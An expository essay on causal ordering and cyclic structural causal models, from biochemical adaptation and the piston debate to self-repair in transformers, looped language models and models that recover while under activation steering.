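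They assume that the last step is saturated, meaning that the reactions which switch ERK on and off run at rates that don't depend on how much ERK is already active. The rate of change of active ERK is then approximately

a × MEK − b

where a is the strength with which MEK activates ERK, and b is the rate at which ERK switches off. Active ERK doesn't appear on the right, just as the level doesn't appear in the balance equation of the tub. When the system has settled, active MEK must equal b/a, however strong the signal arriving at RAS. The level of MEK then determines how much RAF there must be to sustain it, and RAF does the same for RAS. Only ERK changes permanently with the signal. In the settled system the order is therefore MEK → RAF → RAS → ERK, which reverses the first part of the chain.

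The model makes the odd prediction that a drug that inhibits MEK increases the amount of active MEK. Such a drug lowers a. If b is 0.4 and a falls from 1 to 0.8, active MEK rises from 0.4 to 0.5. ERK falls at first, which releases RAS, and the activity of the earlier proteins grows until there is enough active MEK to compensate for the drug's effect.

To test this, Blom and Mooij used single-cell measurements that Karen Sachs and colleagues published in 2005, now a standard benchmark for causal discovery. Sachs and colleagues had proposed a chain for this part of the pathway, RAF → MEK → ERK, in which inhibiting MEK can affect only ERK. When MEK was inhibited, active ERK fell, but active MEK and RAF both rose, as the adaptive model predicts. Both models predict that MEK is related to both RAF and ERK, but only its relation to RAF appears in the data. Of the five observations that Blom and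 Mooij compare, the adaptive model accounts for four and the chain for two.

They also applied a simple causal discovery algorithm, which searches for three variables C, X and Y where X can't have caused C. For example, C could be the decision to give the drug. If C is related to X, X is related to Y, and knowing C doesn't help predict Y once X is known, the algorithm infers that X causes Y. On 500 simulated runs of the adaptive model, it inferred that MEK causes RAF, and never the reverse.

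On the real cells it found no such triple. The drug still helped to predict RAF among cells with the same level of MEK, but the evidence for this (p ≈ 10⁻⁸) was far weaker than the evidence that it helped to predict MEK among cells with the same level of RAF (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁶⁷). Blom and Mooij suggest that real but imperfect adaptation would produce this pattern.

This is modest support for the model. Blom and Mooij do not claim that the model is realistic, and they say that a model with so many adjustable parameters can easily fit a few observations. Neither model explains the result of another treatment in the dataset. That treatment should stimulate the pathway, but it left active MEK much lower than the usual stimulation did, with RAF and ERK about the same. Measurement errors can also produce reversed arrows. The example does show that an arrow from MEK to RAF need not be a mistake by the algorithm.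 According to Blom and Mooij, biologists now think it very likely that ERK feeds back on RAF. If so, a drug that weakens MEK does change RAF, even though RAF activates MEK.

### What a control system keeps constant

Biologists use "homeostasis" for the processes that keep quantities such as body temperature within a range, and they often describe these processes as holding a variable constant. Weinberger thinks this description is wrong even for the Watt governor, the standard mechanical example.

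The governor regulates the speed of a steam engine. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve a little. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. Textbooks say this keeps the speed constant when the load changes, for instance when a factory connects another loom.

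A centrifugal governor can't return a steam engine exactly to its old speed after the load changes. A heavier load needs more steam, the valve lets in more steam only if the governor's arms hang lower, and the arms hang lower only if the engine turns more slowly. In the standard equations, the settled speed varies inversely with the square root of the load, so a load 21% heavier makes the engine about 9% slower. Controllers that could hold a quantity at a chosen value, as a car's cruise control does, came only in the 1920s.

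The governor does match the steam supply exactly to the load. The engine's speed changes at a rate proportional to the driving force of the steam minus the load, so the speed is steady only when the two are equal. This equation corresponds to the balance equation in the bathtub. Once the engine settles, the load determines the steam supply, the steam supply determines the angle of the arms, and the angle, together with gravity and the length of the arms, determines the speed. The steam supply therefore adapts perfectly to a change in the length of the arms. Longer arms change the speed permanently, but the steam supply returns to what the load requires.

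Weinberger applies the same reading to living things. Body temperature and blood pressure vary with the body's needs, and some physiologists prefer the term allostasis, which emphasizes how an organism adjusts its energy supply to changing demand. In such systems, a variable that changes may regulate the system, as the water level does in the tub and the engine's speed does in the governor. If an experimenter held the engine at a fixed speed, the arms would stay at one angle and the valve at one setting, and the steam supply would no longer follow the load.

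## What does an intervention mean when causes run in a loop?

A governed steam engine contains a loop, because the speed moves the valve and the valve changes the speed. Causal ordering describes the settled engine without a loop, but a researcher can also keep the loop and write it as a structural causal model. The result is a cyclic SCM, in which some variables depend on each other. The simplest has two equations:

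x = a·y + u

y = b·x + v

Here u and v come from outside, a is the strength of y's influence on x, and b is the strength of x's influence on y. Substituting each equation into the other gives

x = (u + a·v) / (1 − ab)

y = (v + b·u) / (1 − ab)

There is exactly one solution unless ab = 1, which makes the denominator zero.

Let a = −4 and b = 1, so that a rise in x raises y, and y then pushes x back down. The denominator is 5, so if u rises by 1, x and y both rise by 0.2. But if an experimenter fixes x one unit above its old value, y rises by 1, which is five times as much.

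Raising u is a soft intervention because it adds 1 to the equation for x but leaves y's influence in place. The rise of 0.2 in y lowers x by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so x ends up only 0.2 higher. Fixing x is a hard intervention, which cuts the loop by removing y's influence on x.

In both experiments, y follows the same equation and rises by exactly as much as x, but x moves by a different amount in each. Raising x by one unit through u would require raising u by 5. Fixing a variable inside a loop can therefore amount to a much larger push than the change in the variable suggests.

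### Having a solution and settling into it

The two equations determine which values fit together, but not whether the system ever reaches them. Suppose it works in steps, computing x from the current y, then y from the new x, and so on. With u = 1 and v = 0, starting from zero, x takes the values 1, −3, 13 and −51, moving further and further from the solution of 0.2. Now suppose that x and y change continuously, each at a rate equal to the gap between the right side of its equation and its present value:

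dx/dt = a·y + u − x

dy/dt = b·x + v − y

This time both variables spiral in to 0.2. The structural equations and their solution are the same in both cases. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, make the general point that different dynamics can lead to identical structural causal models.

A solution that the system never reaches can be misleading. With a = 2 and b = 1, the product ab is 2, so the equations still have exactly one solution, x = −(u + 2v). According to this formula, raising u by 1 lowers x by 1, although both influences are positive. In the continuous version, x and y would instead grow without limit. Fixing x would stop the growth, and y would settle at x + v.

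### When every intervention has one outcome

When ab = 1, there may be no solution or infinitely many. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of each. The equations x = y and y = x hold for any value as long as x and y are equal, while x = y + 1 and y = x contradict each other.

An intervention can cause this problem in a model that did not have it. Take the three equations

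x = y + z

y = x

z = x − 3

The only solution to the three equations is x = y = 3 and z = 0. Fixing z at 1 turns the other two equations into x = y + 1 and y = x, which have no solution. If z is fixed at 0 instead, any value of x will do. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) point out in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* that an intervention can also create a solution where there was none. For example, x = y + 1 and y = x have no solution together, but fixing x at 2 removes the first equation and leaves y = 2.

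Unique solvability rules out such cases. Loosely speaking, a group of variables is uniquely solvable if its equations have exactly one solution given the other variables in them. In the three-equation model, the group of x and y fails this test because its equations have either no solution or infinitely many, depending on z. Bongers and colleagues call an SCM simple if every group of its variables passes. An SCM without loops is always simple, and the pair with strengths a and b is simple whenever ab is not 1.

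Bongers and colleagues prove that simple SCMs keep most of the convenient properties of models without loops. A hard intervention on any number of variables in a simple SCM produces another simple SCM, so every such intervention has a well-defined outcome, or a single probability distribution if the outside variables are random. The same holds for counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a given case if something had been different.

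One can also eliminate variables by substitution without changing what the model implies about the others. Eliminating y from the first example leaves x = 0.2u − 0.8v. The arrows in the graph have their usual causal meaning, which is not guaranteed for every cyclic model. The graph still shows which variables must be statistically independent, although the rule for reading off these independences is generally weaker than the rule for graphs without loops.

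Simplicity does not guarantee that the system settles. The runaway pair with a = 2 and b = 1 is simple.

### From rates of change to structural equations

Many cyclic SCMs describe the resting states of systems that change over time. To derive one, Mooij and colleagues start with a differential equation for each variable's rate of change. At rest every rate is zero, which gives one equation per variable. They label each equation with the variable whose rate it came from, and solve it for that variable. Holding a variable fixed removes its equation and leaves the others unchanged, so the labels are needed to show which equation to remove.

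One of their examples is a row of masses between two walls, joined by springs and slowed by friction. If the springs are identical, each mass comes to rest midway between its neighbours:

Qᵢ = (Qᵢ₋₁ + Qᵢ₊₁) / 2

where Qᵢ is the position of mass i. This is a model with loops, because each mass depends on its neighbours and they depend on it. If the walls are 5 units apart, four masses come to rest at 1, 2, 3 and 4. If someone then holds the second mass at position 3, the equations for the other masses give 1.5, about 3.67 and about 4.33. Friction makes sure that the masses get there.

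Holding a variable here means keeping it at one value from the start and never releasing it. Mooij and colleagues show that one can think of this as the work of an ideal control system, which monitors the variable and pushes it back whenever it strays. For the pair with a = −4 and b = 1, suppose such a controller adds λ(1 − x) to the rate of change of x, while u and v are zero. Then x settles at

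x = λ / (5 + λ)

A controller of strength 5 raises x only to 0.5, and one of strength 95 raises it to 0.95. A hard intervention is the limit as the strength λ grows without bound. Softer interventions form a continuous range between no intervention and a hard one, and the loop still partly resists them. Kalinin (2026) cautions in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* that it is safest to let the system settle at each strength before increasing the strength, because taking the two limits in the opposite order gives the same answer only under a further stability condition.

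The derivation by Mooij and colleagues assumes that, under every intervention of interest, the system has a single resting state and reaches it from any starting point. This is a strong assumption, and a standard model of rabbits and wolves violates it. The model has two resting states, one with no animals and one with a fixed number of each species. From almost any other starting point, the two populations rise and fall in an endless cycle. The equations for the resting states still have solutions, but those solutions don't describe how the populations behave.

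### A resting state that depends on the past

Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, argue that no SCM can fully describe some systems, including some that settle. Their main example is the enzyme reaction described earlier, in which raw material S and free enzyme E form a complex C. Every enzyme molecule is either free or part of the complex, so the total E + C never changes. The system's resting state depends on this total, and therefore on how much enzyme there was at the start.

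In their simulations, raw material arrives at a rate of 0.4, the binding rate is 1, and the complex falls apart at a rate of 0.3 and releases product at a rate of 1.1. At rest, C must be 0.4/1.1, or about 0.36. If the total amount of enzyme is 1, E settles at about 0.64 and S at 0.8. If the total is 2, E settles at about 1.64 and S at about 0.31.

Setting the rates of change to zero gives the structural equations

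S = (0.4 + 0.3C) / E

E = 1.4C / S

C = SE / 1.4

The equations for E and C are the same equation rearranged, so there are only two independent equations for three unknowns. Both resting states above satisfy them, as do infinitely many others, and the total amount of enzyme doesn't appear in them.

To prove that no other SCM would do better, Blom and colleagues consider experiments that hold every variable but one fixed. If an experimenter fixes E, C and the product, S settles at (0.4 + 0.3C)/E, whatever the starting amounts. Any correct SCM must therefore contain this equation for S. The same argument for the other variables gives the equations already found. These equations are therefore the only candidates, and they cannot determine which resting state the undisturbed system reaches.

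The proof depends on treating the complex as something one can intervene on. Blom and colleagues note that if nobody intervenes on C, one can leave it out of the model, and an ordinary SCM then describes the other variables completely. The new equation for the enzyme is

E = 1.4 × total / (1.4 + S)

which does contain the total.

Causal constraints models are intended for the general case. Each equation in these models comes with a list of the interventions under which it still holds, whereas in an SCM each equation belongs to a single variable. The equation E + C = total holds unless someone intervenes on E or C. In a market, supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price, while the gas law holds under every intervention.

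An SCM for the pressure and temperature of a gas in a fixed volume needs two copies of the gas law, one solved for each variable. Fixing both variables removes both copies, so the SCM allows physically impossible combinations. A causal constraints model keeps the law, so it has no solution for those combinations. Such a model of the rabbits and wolves also has no solution unless the populations start exactly at a resting state, which is correct because they otherwise never settle.

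Blom and colleagues prove that a causal constraints model exists for every system whose differential equations have a unique solution under each intervention. However, the model in their proof only lists the outcomes of interventions, with a separate constraint for each set of variables that someone might fix and the resulting resting state written into that constraint. Blom and colleagues acknowledge that this model is not economical. Useful models come from finding quantities that stay constant, like the total amount of enzyme. Causal constraints models also have no graph that researchers can read the way they read an SCM's graph.

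Bongers, Blom and Mooij take a different approach in a companion work, *Causal Modeling of Dynamical Systems* (2018), where they remark that causal constraints models appear too flexible in general. They accept SCMs with several solutions, as long as the solutions include every state in which the system can come to rest. The enzyme reaction has an SCM in this weaker sense. Whether SCMs are adequate for such systems therefore depends on whether the model must also determine which resting state the system will reach.

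### A gas under a movable piston

A related dispute concerns graphs that researchers derive from settled systems. It began with Dash's *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models* (2003). The standard example is a gas in a cylinder closed by a piston with a mass on top. A heat bath sets the temperature T, and in suitable units the gas law is PV = T. If T is 12 and the mass presses on the gas with a pressure of 3, the piston rests where the gas has a volume of 4.

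While the piston is moving, the gas's volume and temperature determine its pressure. The difference between that pressure and the load determines the piston's acceleration, which changes its velocity, which changes the volume. This is a loop from volume to pressure and back.

When the piston has stopped, its velocity and acceleration are zero, which is possible only if the pressure equals the load. The settled system therefore has the causal ordering already given for a gas at constant pressure, with the mass now included:

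mass → pressure → volume, with temperature → volume

Now someone pushes a pin through the side of the cylinder to hold the piston in place. Volume and temperature then determine the pressure, and the mass has no effect because the pin carries any extra weight. The table compares the two arrangements.

| Change | Piston free | Piston pinned at volume 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | pressure 3, volume 4 | pressure 3, volume 4 |
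| Temperature doubled to 24 | pressure 3, volume 8 | pressure 6, volume 4 |
| Mass increased until it presses with 4 | pressure 4, volume 3 | pressure 3, volume 4 |

Dash asked whether one can predict the results in the last column from the graph of the free piston. One usually represents a hard intervention on the volume by deleting the arrows into it, which here leaves only mass → pressure. According to this graph, heating the pinned gas leaves its pressure at 3, but the pressure actually rises to 6. If one instead starts with the model of the moving piston, fixes the volume there and lets everything else settle, the resulting graph is correct, with arrows from volume and temperature to pressure.

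Letting a system settle and then intervening can therefore give a different graph from intervening and then letting it settle. Dash calls the property that fails in such cases equilibration-manipulation commutability. Much causal research uses the first order. Researchers collect data from settled systems, infer a graph and use it to predict the effects of interventions. Dash simulated pistons with friction and random variation, inferred graphs from the data, and concluded that models learned from settled systems of this kind do not support causal reasoning.

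Some interventions leave the system with no resting state. If an intervention held the upward force of the gas on the piston at 4, against a load of 3, however far the piston rose, the piston would never stop. The graph of the moving piston shows this, because the intervention breaks its only feedback loop, but the graph of the settled system does not.

The problem arises when a variable affects its own rate of change only through other variables. The volume of the gas affects the piston's acceleration only through the pressure, just as the water level in the bathtub affects its own rate of change only through the outflow. Dash argues that such systems are common, and the examples include oscillating springs, objects moving through thick liquids and a standard amplifier circuit.

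### Holding a variable and letting go of it

Dash's conclusion that graphs of such settled systems are inadequate depends on a requirement that Dash and Marek Druzdzel call the manipulation postulate. Under this postulate, intervening on a variable in a causal graph can remove arrows into that variable but cannot change anything else. The graph of the free piston violates the postulate because inserting the pin creates arrows from volume and temperature to pressure.

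In *Intervening and Letting Go*, Weinberger argues that the postulate is arbitrary, even though it seems close to a definition of a causal graph. Suppose the pin starts in place. The correct graph has arrows from volume and temperature to pressure, and it satisfies the postulate. If someone pulls the pin, the mass determines the pressure and the volume starts to depend on the temperature. The graph of the pinned piston can't predict this, just as the graph of the free piston can't predict what happens when the pin goes in.

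The only difference is that causal notation has a symbol for holding a variable fixed, Pearl's do, but none for releasing it. Because inserting the pin counts as an intervention and removing it doesn't, only the graph that fails to predict the effect of inserting it is treated as having made a false prediction. In Weinberger's view, each graph is correct for its own arrangement. Letting a model settle, as Dash did with the moving piston, already represents releasing a variable.

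This also explains why the order of the two operations matters. Dash describes interventions as shocks that knock a system out of equilibrium. If someone pushes the piston down and releases it, it returns to a volume of 4, and the graph of the free piston applies again. But the do operator represents a clamp. Holding the piston at a volume of 5 brings the gas to a new resting state, with a pressure of 2.4, and keeps the piston from returning to 4. The volume can't be held fixed and adjust at the same time, so there is no reason to expect the two orders to give the same result.

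The weakest point in this defence is the arrow from pressure to volume in the free piston. Testing it would require an action that affects the volume only by changing the pressure. Weinberger suggests adding mass, but while the piston moves down, the added mass raises the pressure by reducing the volume. Weinberger admits that no physical action indisputably counts as an intervention on the pressure.

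Weinberger's alternative argument uses temperature. In the free piston, the load fixes the pressure, and the volume at that pressure depends on the temperature. Heating the gas therefore changes T, which relates volume to pressure in V = T/P, without changing the pressure. Weinberger takes this as evidence that pressure causes volume. In the pinned piston, heating changes the pressure but not the volume, so by the same reasoning volume causes pressure.

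The argument is coherent, but it relies on treating a change in the relation between two variables as equivalent to an intervention on one of them. Weinberger concedes that this equivalence has not been rigorously defended, and that a critic might take this as a new reason to reject graphs of settled systems.

### Which equation does the pin replace?

The disagreement looks smaller if one keeps track of which equation each intervention changes. With a free piston, the balance of forces determines the pressure, and the gas law determines the volume. Deleting the arrows into the volume would mean suspending the gas law, which no pin can do. A real pin replaces the balance of forces, as the hose did in the bathtub. Blom and colleagues define interventions by the equations they change. Under that definition, the graph of the free piston leads to errors only if one assumes that holding a variable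 fixed must replace the equation that determined it.

In *Causal Modeling of Dynamical Systems*, Bongers and colleagues go further and define a way of letting a model settle that does commute with intervention, provided that the system converges. They keep each equation attached to the variable whose motion it describes, even when the system is at rest. For the piston, one can write the balance of forces as an equation for the volume:

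V = V + (P − load)

P = T/V

The first equation has V on both sides and is true exactly when the pressure equals the load. Pinning the piston removes this equation and leaves P = T/V, which is correct. If something holds the upward force at 4 against a load of 3, the first equation becomes V = V + 1. This has no solution, which is also correct, because the piston never comes to rest.

So Dash's result depends partly on the method of deriving the settled graph. Causal ordering reassigns the equations when the system settles, and this reassignment makes the order of operations matter. But keeping the old assignment has drawbacks. The model is not simple, because V = V + (P − load) does not determine V when P is given. Its graph also contains an arrow from temperature to pressure, although heating the gas under a free piston has no lasting effect on the pressure. The graph derived by causal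 ordering shows this independence.

Dash and Weinberger agree about what any gas would do. Dash is right that a graph inferred from data taken after a system settles can give false predictions about holding a variable fixed, and that a researcher cannot tell this from the graph. Weinberger accepts that this is a practical limitation, and recommends using a model of how the system changes over time to find out which variables one must leave alone. But Weinberger is right that the same graph correctly predicts the effects of heating the gas or adding mass, and that discarding it would lose those predictions. Calling the graph inadequate without qualification therefore goes too far, but it is incomplete without a statement of which variables are free to adjust, and a researcher with only settled data may be unable to supply one.

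Kalinin adds an argument that supports Weinberger's side. Setting the volume of a gas to 3 is an incomplete experiment, because it leaves both pressure and temperature unknown, and one equation can determine only one of them. If a heat bath keeps the temperature at 12, the pressure rises to 4. If the pressure stays at 3, the temperature falls to 9. Kalinin therefore requires a description of an intervention to include both the variable being fixed and the variable the law then determines. With both specified, the law becomes an ordinary structural equation.

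Kalinin describes this contribution as a narrow refinement of causal constraints models. It makes explicit which variable responds, a choice that Dash's notation leaves out. The researcher can't make this choice freely, because the system's surroundings determine which variable responds, and identifying it requires knowing how the system behaves before it comes to rest. Kalinin therefore derives such laws from differential equations. The loop disappears in these equations once each variable is indexed by time, because the volume at one moment affects the pressure, which then affects the volume a moment later. This applies to physical systems in which influences take time to travel, and Kalinin accepts that cyclic SCMs remain legitimate as coarser descriptions.

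Models that include time can also represent holding a variable for a while and then releasing it. The piston returns to where it was, but the enzyme reaction may not. Suppose the total amount of enzyme is 1, and an experimenter raises the free enzyme from 0.64 to 1 and holds it there until the system settles. The complex is again at 0.36, so the total is now 1.36. When the experimenter releases the free enzyme, nothing changes, because the system has already settled. The raw material stays at about 0.51 instead of returning to 0.8.

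## Does equilibrium theory apply to a transformer, which has no loops?

If you widen a bathtub's drain or ablate a transformer's head, other parts of the system respond, and the output ends up closer to its old value than the change alone would have left it. However, no published work seems to apply causal ordering or cyclic SCMs to self-repair. The nearest is the toy model of McGrath and colleagues, which is an SCM without loops. The argument below about single forward passes is therefore by analogy, and researchers have tested only parts of it.

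### What does not carry over

A forward pass has no loops, so every ablation has exactly one result, whereas a cyclic SCM can have no solution or more than one.

A transformer also has no settling time. One can measure the bathtub's outflow both during the surge and after it. The direct effect of an ablation corresponds to the surge, but it never occurs by itself in the ablated network, because the later components have already responded by the time the network produces a logit.

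In perfect adaptation, the output returns fully to its original level after a perturbation. A transformer's forward pass has no process that keeps running until it restores a balance, and Rushing and Nanda found that repair was usually incomplete and sometimes excessive.

Running the causal ordering algorithm on a forward pass adds nothing, because it solves the equations in the order in which the network computes them. The equation for the first component contains only its own output and the prompt, and each later equation adds one unknown. The algorithm also ignores the numbers in the equations, so it would draw a path from a head to the logit even if a later neuron cancelled the head's effect completely. Blom and Mooij's test for perfect adaptation can't be applied either, because it needs two orderings and a forward pass has only one.

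The idea that an effect depends on which other variables are free to respond still applies to transformers. Heating a gas raises its pressure if a pin holds the piston in place, but increases its volume if the piston can move. Gong and colleagues similarly conclude that the causal importance of a transformer component depends on which other components remain available.

### Restoration without feedback

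A system can return to its old output without any feedback. Blom and Mooij cite an exhaustive search of three-node biochemical networks, which found two main designs that adapt. One is ordinary negative feedback, in which the output C raises B, and B lowers C. The other is the incoherent feedforward loop, which contains no cycle despite its name. An input raises A. A raises C directly, but it also raises B, which lowers C. The design is called "incoherent" because these two paths from A to C have opposite signs.

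Blom and Mooij work through this design in an appendix. With the constants set to 1 and some details of the reactions left out, the rates of change of B and C are

rate of B = A − B

rate of C = A(1 − C) − B·C

At rest, the first equation gives B = A. Substituting this into the second gives A(1 − C) = A·C, so C = 0.5 for any value of A above zero. If A doubles from 1 to 2, C begins to rise, because B is still near 1. As B climbs to 2, C falls back to 0.5. So C adapts perfectly to the input, although intervening on C would not change A or B.

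Causal ordering does not detect the adaptation at first, because A appears in the equation for C. Blom and Mooij fix this by replacing B with the ratio R = B/A. At rest, the equation for R contains only constants, and the equation for C contains R but not A, so there is no longer a path from the input to C. Whether the algorithm can detect adaptation therefore depends on the choice of variables.

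A head and a neuron that erases its effect are wired like the biochemical network. If the head adds x to a logit and the neuron responds by adding −γx, the logit still changes by (1 − γ)x, which is zero only if γ is exactly 1. In the biochemical network, A multiplies both the term that raises C and the term that lowers it, so A cancels out of C's resting value whatever the constants are, even though the constants affect that value. The terms in a transformer's logit add instead, so exact cancellation would be a coincidence, and we should expect this kind of wiring to produce partial repair.

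The final normalisation is closer to the biochemical design, because the residual stream r affects the logit w·r/σ by two opposing paths, through w·r and through σ. If every entry of r doubled, both would double and the logit would stay the same. Normalisation therefore exactly cancels a change in the stream's length, but it doesn't cancel the change in direction that an ablation usually causes too.

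The two biochemical designs also correct different disturbances. With feedback, C returns to its old value even if someone changes how strongly A or B acts on it. In the feedforward design, such a change shifts C permanently, because B responds only to A.

The evidence from GPT-2 small seems to fit the feedforward design better. The backup heads responded to the loss of the name movers but not to other damage of similar severity. A system that monitored the quality of its answer should have responded to both. Copy suppression is less selective, because it lowers a prediction whichever component wrote it, but it too can respond only to what earlier components have written.

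### Depth as time

Indexing each variable by time removes the loop from a model, which Weinberger calls rolling it out. A transformer already has this form, with layers in place of moments. The residual stream corresponds to the water level, because each layer adds to what is already there. The main difference is that each layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes at every step.

Suppose that several layers in a row rewrite a concept from the context. Let s be the strength of the concept in the stream, and c the strength that the context supports. If each layer closes a fraction k of the gap, then

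next s = s + k(c − s)

Let c be 1 and k be 0.5. If a researcher sets s to 0 after one layer and leaves the later layers alone, s will be 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 after the next three. This is like pushing the piston down and letting it go. Setting s to 0 after every layer is like clamping the piston down. If three layers follow the single push, one eighth of the displacement remains at the output, whereas clamping preserves all of it.

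If k is 0, no later layer rewrites the concept. A single change then persists to the end, and the push has the same effect as the clamp. Comparing the two interventions therefore gives a rough measure of how much the later layers restore the concept.

The value of k can differ between concepts. Patrawala and colleagues measured responses between neighbouring layers that correspond to a k near 1 in some directions and about −0.5 in others. Where k is negative, a push would grow for at least one layer instead of fading.

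### One variable per concept

Researchers often summarise a model's computation with one variable per concept. They might write that the model identifies the country as Italy, which leads it to answer "lira". But the network has a separate value for "Italy" after every layer. Weinberger points out that using a single variable for a quantity that changes over time is a substantial assumption. Effects must have had enough time to respond to their causes and, in a model of a settled system, the values must have stopped changing.

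A transformer needs enough layers to settle, just as a system with loops needs enough time. The concept has to reach a stable value early enough for the components that use it to respond in later layers. If it becomes stable only in the last layer, the summary describes a result that nothing else in the network can use.

The summary must also correctly predict the effect of every intervention it is meant to cover. Setting "country" to France must have the same effect whichever head the researcher uses, and whether the change starts at layer 20 or layer 25. If the effects differ, these are different experiments, just as raising a water level with a hose differs from raising it by weakening gravity. And because the summary has only one value for the concept, fixing that value must mean holding it through all the remaining layers that could change it. A change at one layer that later layers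 undo is a different intervention.

These conditions can fail in ordinary transformers. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) examined Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 separate layers. They approximated the stream at each layer and token as a sum of a few vectors, each associated with a word, and counted where each word's vector appeared. On a prompt about sport, words for related ideas that the model never wrote appeared 123 times in the middle layers but never in the last eight, where the words it did write appeared 116 times. A single variable for one of these unwritten ideas would therefore have no single correct value. A researcher would have to restrict the summary to the middle layers or use separate variables for early and late layers.

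The summary contains a loop when two concepts influence each other at different depths. For instance, a city represented at layer 10 might strengthen a country at layer 11, which then strengthens the city at layer 12. No arrow runs backwards when each concept is labelled with its layer, but the summary drops the layer numbers, so "city" and "country" each cause the other and the summary is a cyclic SCM.

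A concept that depends only on its own earlier values doesn't create such a loop. At rest, s = s + k(c − s) reduces to s = c if k is not zero. If k is zero, any value of s satisfies the equation, so the final strength depends on its initial value, as the resting state of the enzyme reaction depends on the initial amount of enzyme.

Even when the cyclic SCM has a single solution, the network may run out of layers before reaching it. Take x = 1 − 0.5y and y = x, which have the solution x = 2/3. If the layers compute x and y in turn, starting from zero, x takes the values 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625. Four rounds come close to the solution, but one round overshoots it by half. With the earlier example's strength of −4 instead of −0.5, each further round would take x further from the solution.

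### Networks that reuse their layers

The time scale can determine which variables are set from outside a model. In a single forward pass, both the text and the weights are set from outside. When a model generates an answer, its own output becomes part of the text. During training, the output affects the weights. Equilibrium theory more plausibly applies at these longer time scales, and also to networks that run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token.

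Such networks are called looped or depth-recurrent models. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes one design. A first set of layers reads the prompt and produces a representation e. The state s starts as random noise, and a block of layers then updates it many times:

next s = core(e, s)

A fixed point is a state that this update leaves unchanged. The random start and the repeated use of e make the block more likely to settle at a fixed point that depends on the prompt. Without e, the state could come to depend less on the prompt over many rounds.

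*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney and Arroyo, 2026) reports that in many of the looped models studied, each layer in the block converged to its own fixed point. The state still changed from one layer to the next within a round, but it went through the same sequence in every round. The behaviour of the attention heads also became constant. A summary with one variable per concept would therefore need to specify the layer within the block.

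*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) uses this convergence in training. The closer the states get to fixed points, the less the path to them matters, so training can trace errors back through only the last few rounds. An equilibrium model also leaves out the path.

Where the prompt enters a looped model makes a large difference. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) distinguishes models that receive the prompt again in every round, such as Huginn, from models that carry it only in the looped state, such as Ouro. In the first kind, the prompt is a lasting outside influence, like the faucet of the bathtub. The second kind can't have a single resting state that it reaches from every starting point, because the prompt would then be lost. Its resting state has to depend on its history, as in the enzyme reaction. An ordinary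 SCM with a single solution therefore suits Huginn better than Ouro.

Wang and Reid ran experiments on both models that come close to comparing a push with a clamp. Ouro runs its full stack of 48 layers four times. For each concept, the researchers computed a direction in the stream that, on average, raises the score of the concept's word at the end of the loop. They then took prompts whose answer depends on an unstated concept, such as a country, replaced that concept's signal with another's, and counted how often the answer changed to match.

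When they kept the replacement in place through loops 2 to 4, the answer changed in 38% of trials. When they made it only in loop 2, 3 or 4, the answer changed in 21%, 29% and 25% of trials, respectively. This difference doesn't prove recovery, because replacing in three loops is also a larger intervention. The trials in which changing only loop 2 failed to change the answer give better evidence. In those trials, the new answer had risen to a median rank of 7 among all tokens by the end of loop 2. By the end of loop 4 it had fallen to 44, and the original answer was back at rank 1.

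No loop comes after loop 4, so the change there must have failed for another reason. By then the original answer was at rank 1, and the replacement lifted the new answer only to a median rank of 11. So a change can fail because later loops undo it or, when it is made late, because it is too weak to displace the old answer.

Removing a concept gave a similar result. When Wang and Reid deleted one concept's direction in loop 2 alone, Ouro kept all 42 of its correct answers. When they deleted it in all the loops they targeted, Ouro kept 71%. But when they removed the ten directions that best accounted for the state in loop 2, Ouro kept only 6 of the 42. Removing ten random directions left at least 87% of the answers correct. This pattern makes sense if Ouro carries the prompt only in its state, because later loops can then rebuild one missing concept from the rest of the state, but not if too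 much of the rest is also missing.

Huginn applies a block of four layers for a variable number of rounds, 16 in these experiments. Wang and Reid replaced the prompt representation partway through with that of a prompt differing by one word. The final answer switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, including those where they made the replacement after round 12. The old answer faded within about two rounds, and the new one came close to rank 1 within about four. When they cut off the prompt representation at round 8, the median rank of the right answer worsened from 11 to 2,749 in one round, and then to about 40,000, no better than chance.

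So Huginn's state follows its input regardless of its earlier state. Similarly, turning the bathtub's faucet changes the resting state, and the old water soon stops mattering. A brief edit to Huginn's state should also fade. Editing a concept in a late group of rounds did have almost no effect, except in the last group. However, the directions that Wang and Reid used are accurate for only about two rounds, so these edits may have failed because they missed the concept. The experiment with the replaced prompt doesn't have this problem.

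Wang and Reid tested one pretrained model of each kind, and the two models, Ouro and Huginn, also differ in how their developers trained them. The experiments therefore don't establish that supplying the prompt in every round causes the difference in behaviour.

### Text that the model reads back

When an ordinary transformer generates text, a change to the network can alter the text, and the altered text can lead to a correction.

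*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* measures such corrections while the disturbance continues. The researchers asked five models to explain ordinary subjects while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while the steering vector pushed it towards human body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability. A second language model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

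This resembles adaptation more closely than anything in a single pass, because the output moves back while the change is still in place. But the recovery is rare and incomplete. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.8% of 4,877 responses, and the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. In 7,892 trials without steering, no model restarted. The measure counts only explicit restarts, so it misses responses that drift back to the subject without one.

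To separate the effect of the vector from that of the text, the researchers turned off steering and had the same model continue the off-topic beginnings of steered answers. This removed the disturbance but kept the text it had produced. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of these restarts succeeded, compared with about half under steering. The off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a correction, and continued steering makes corrections rarer and less likely to succeed.

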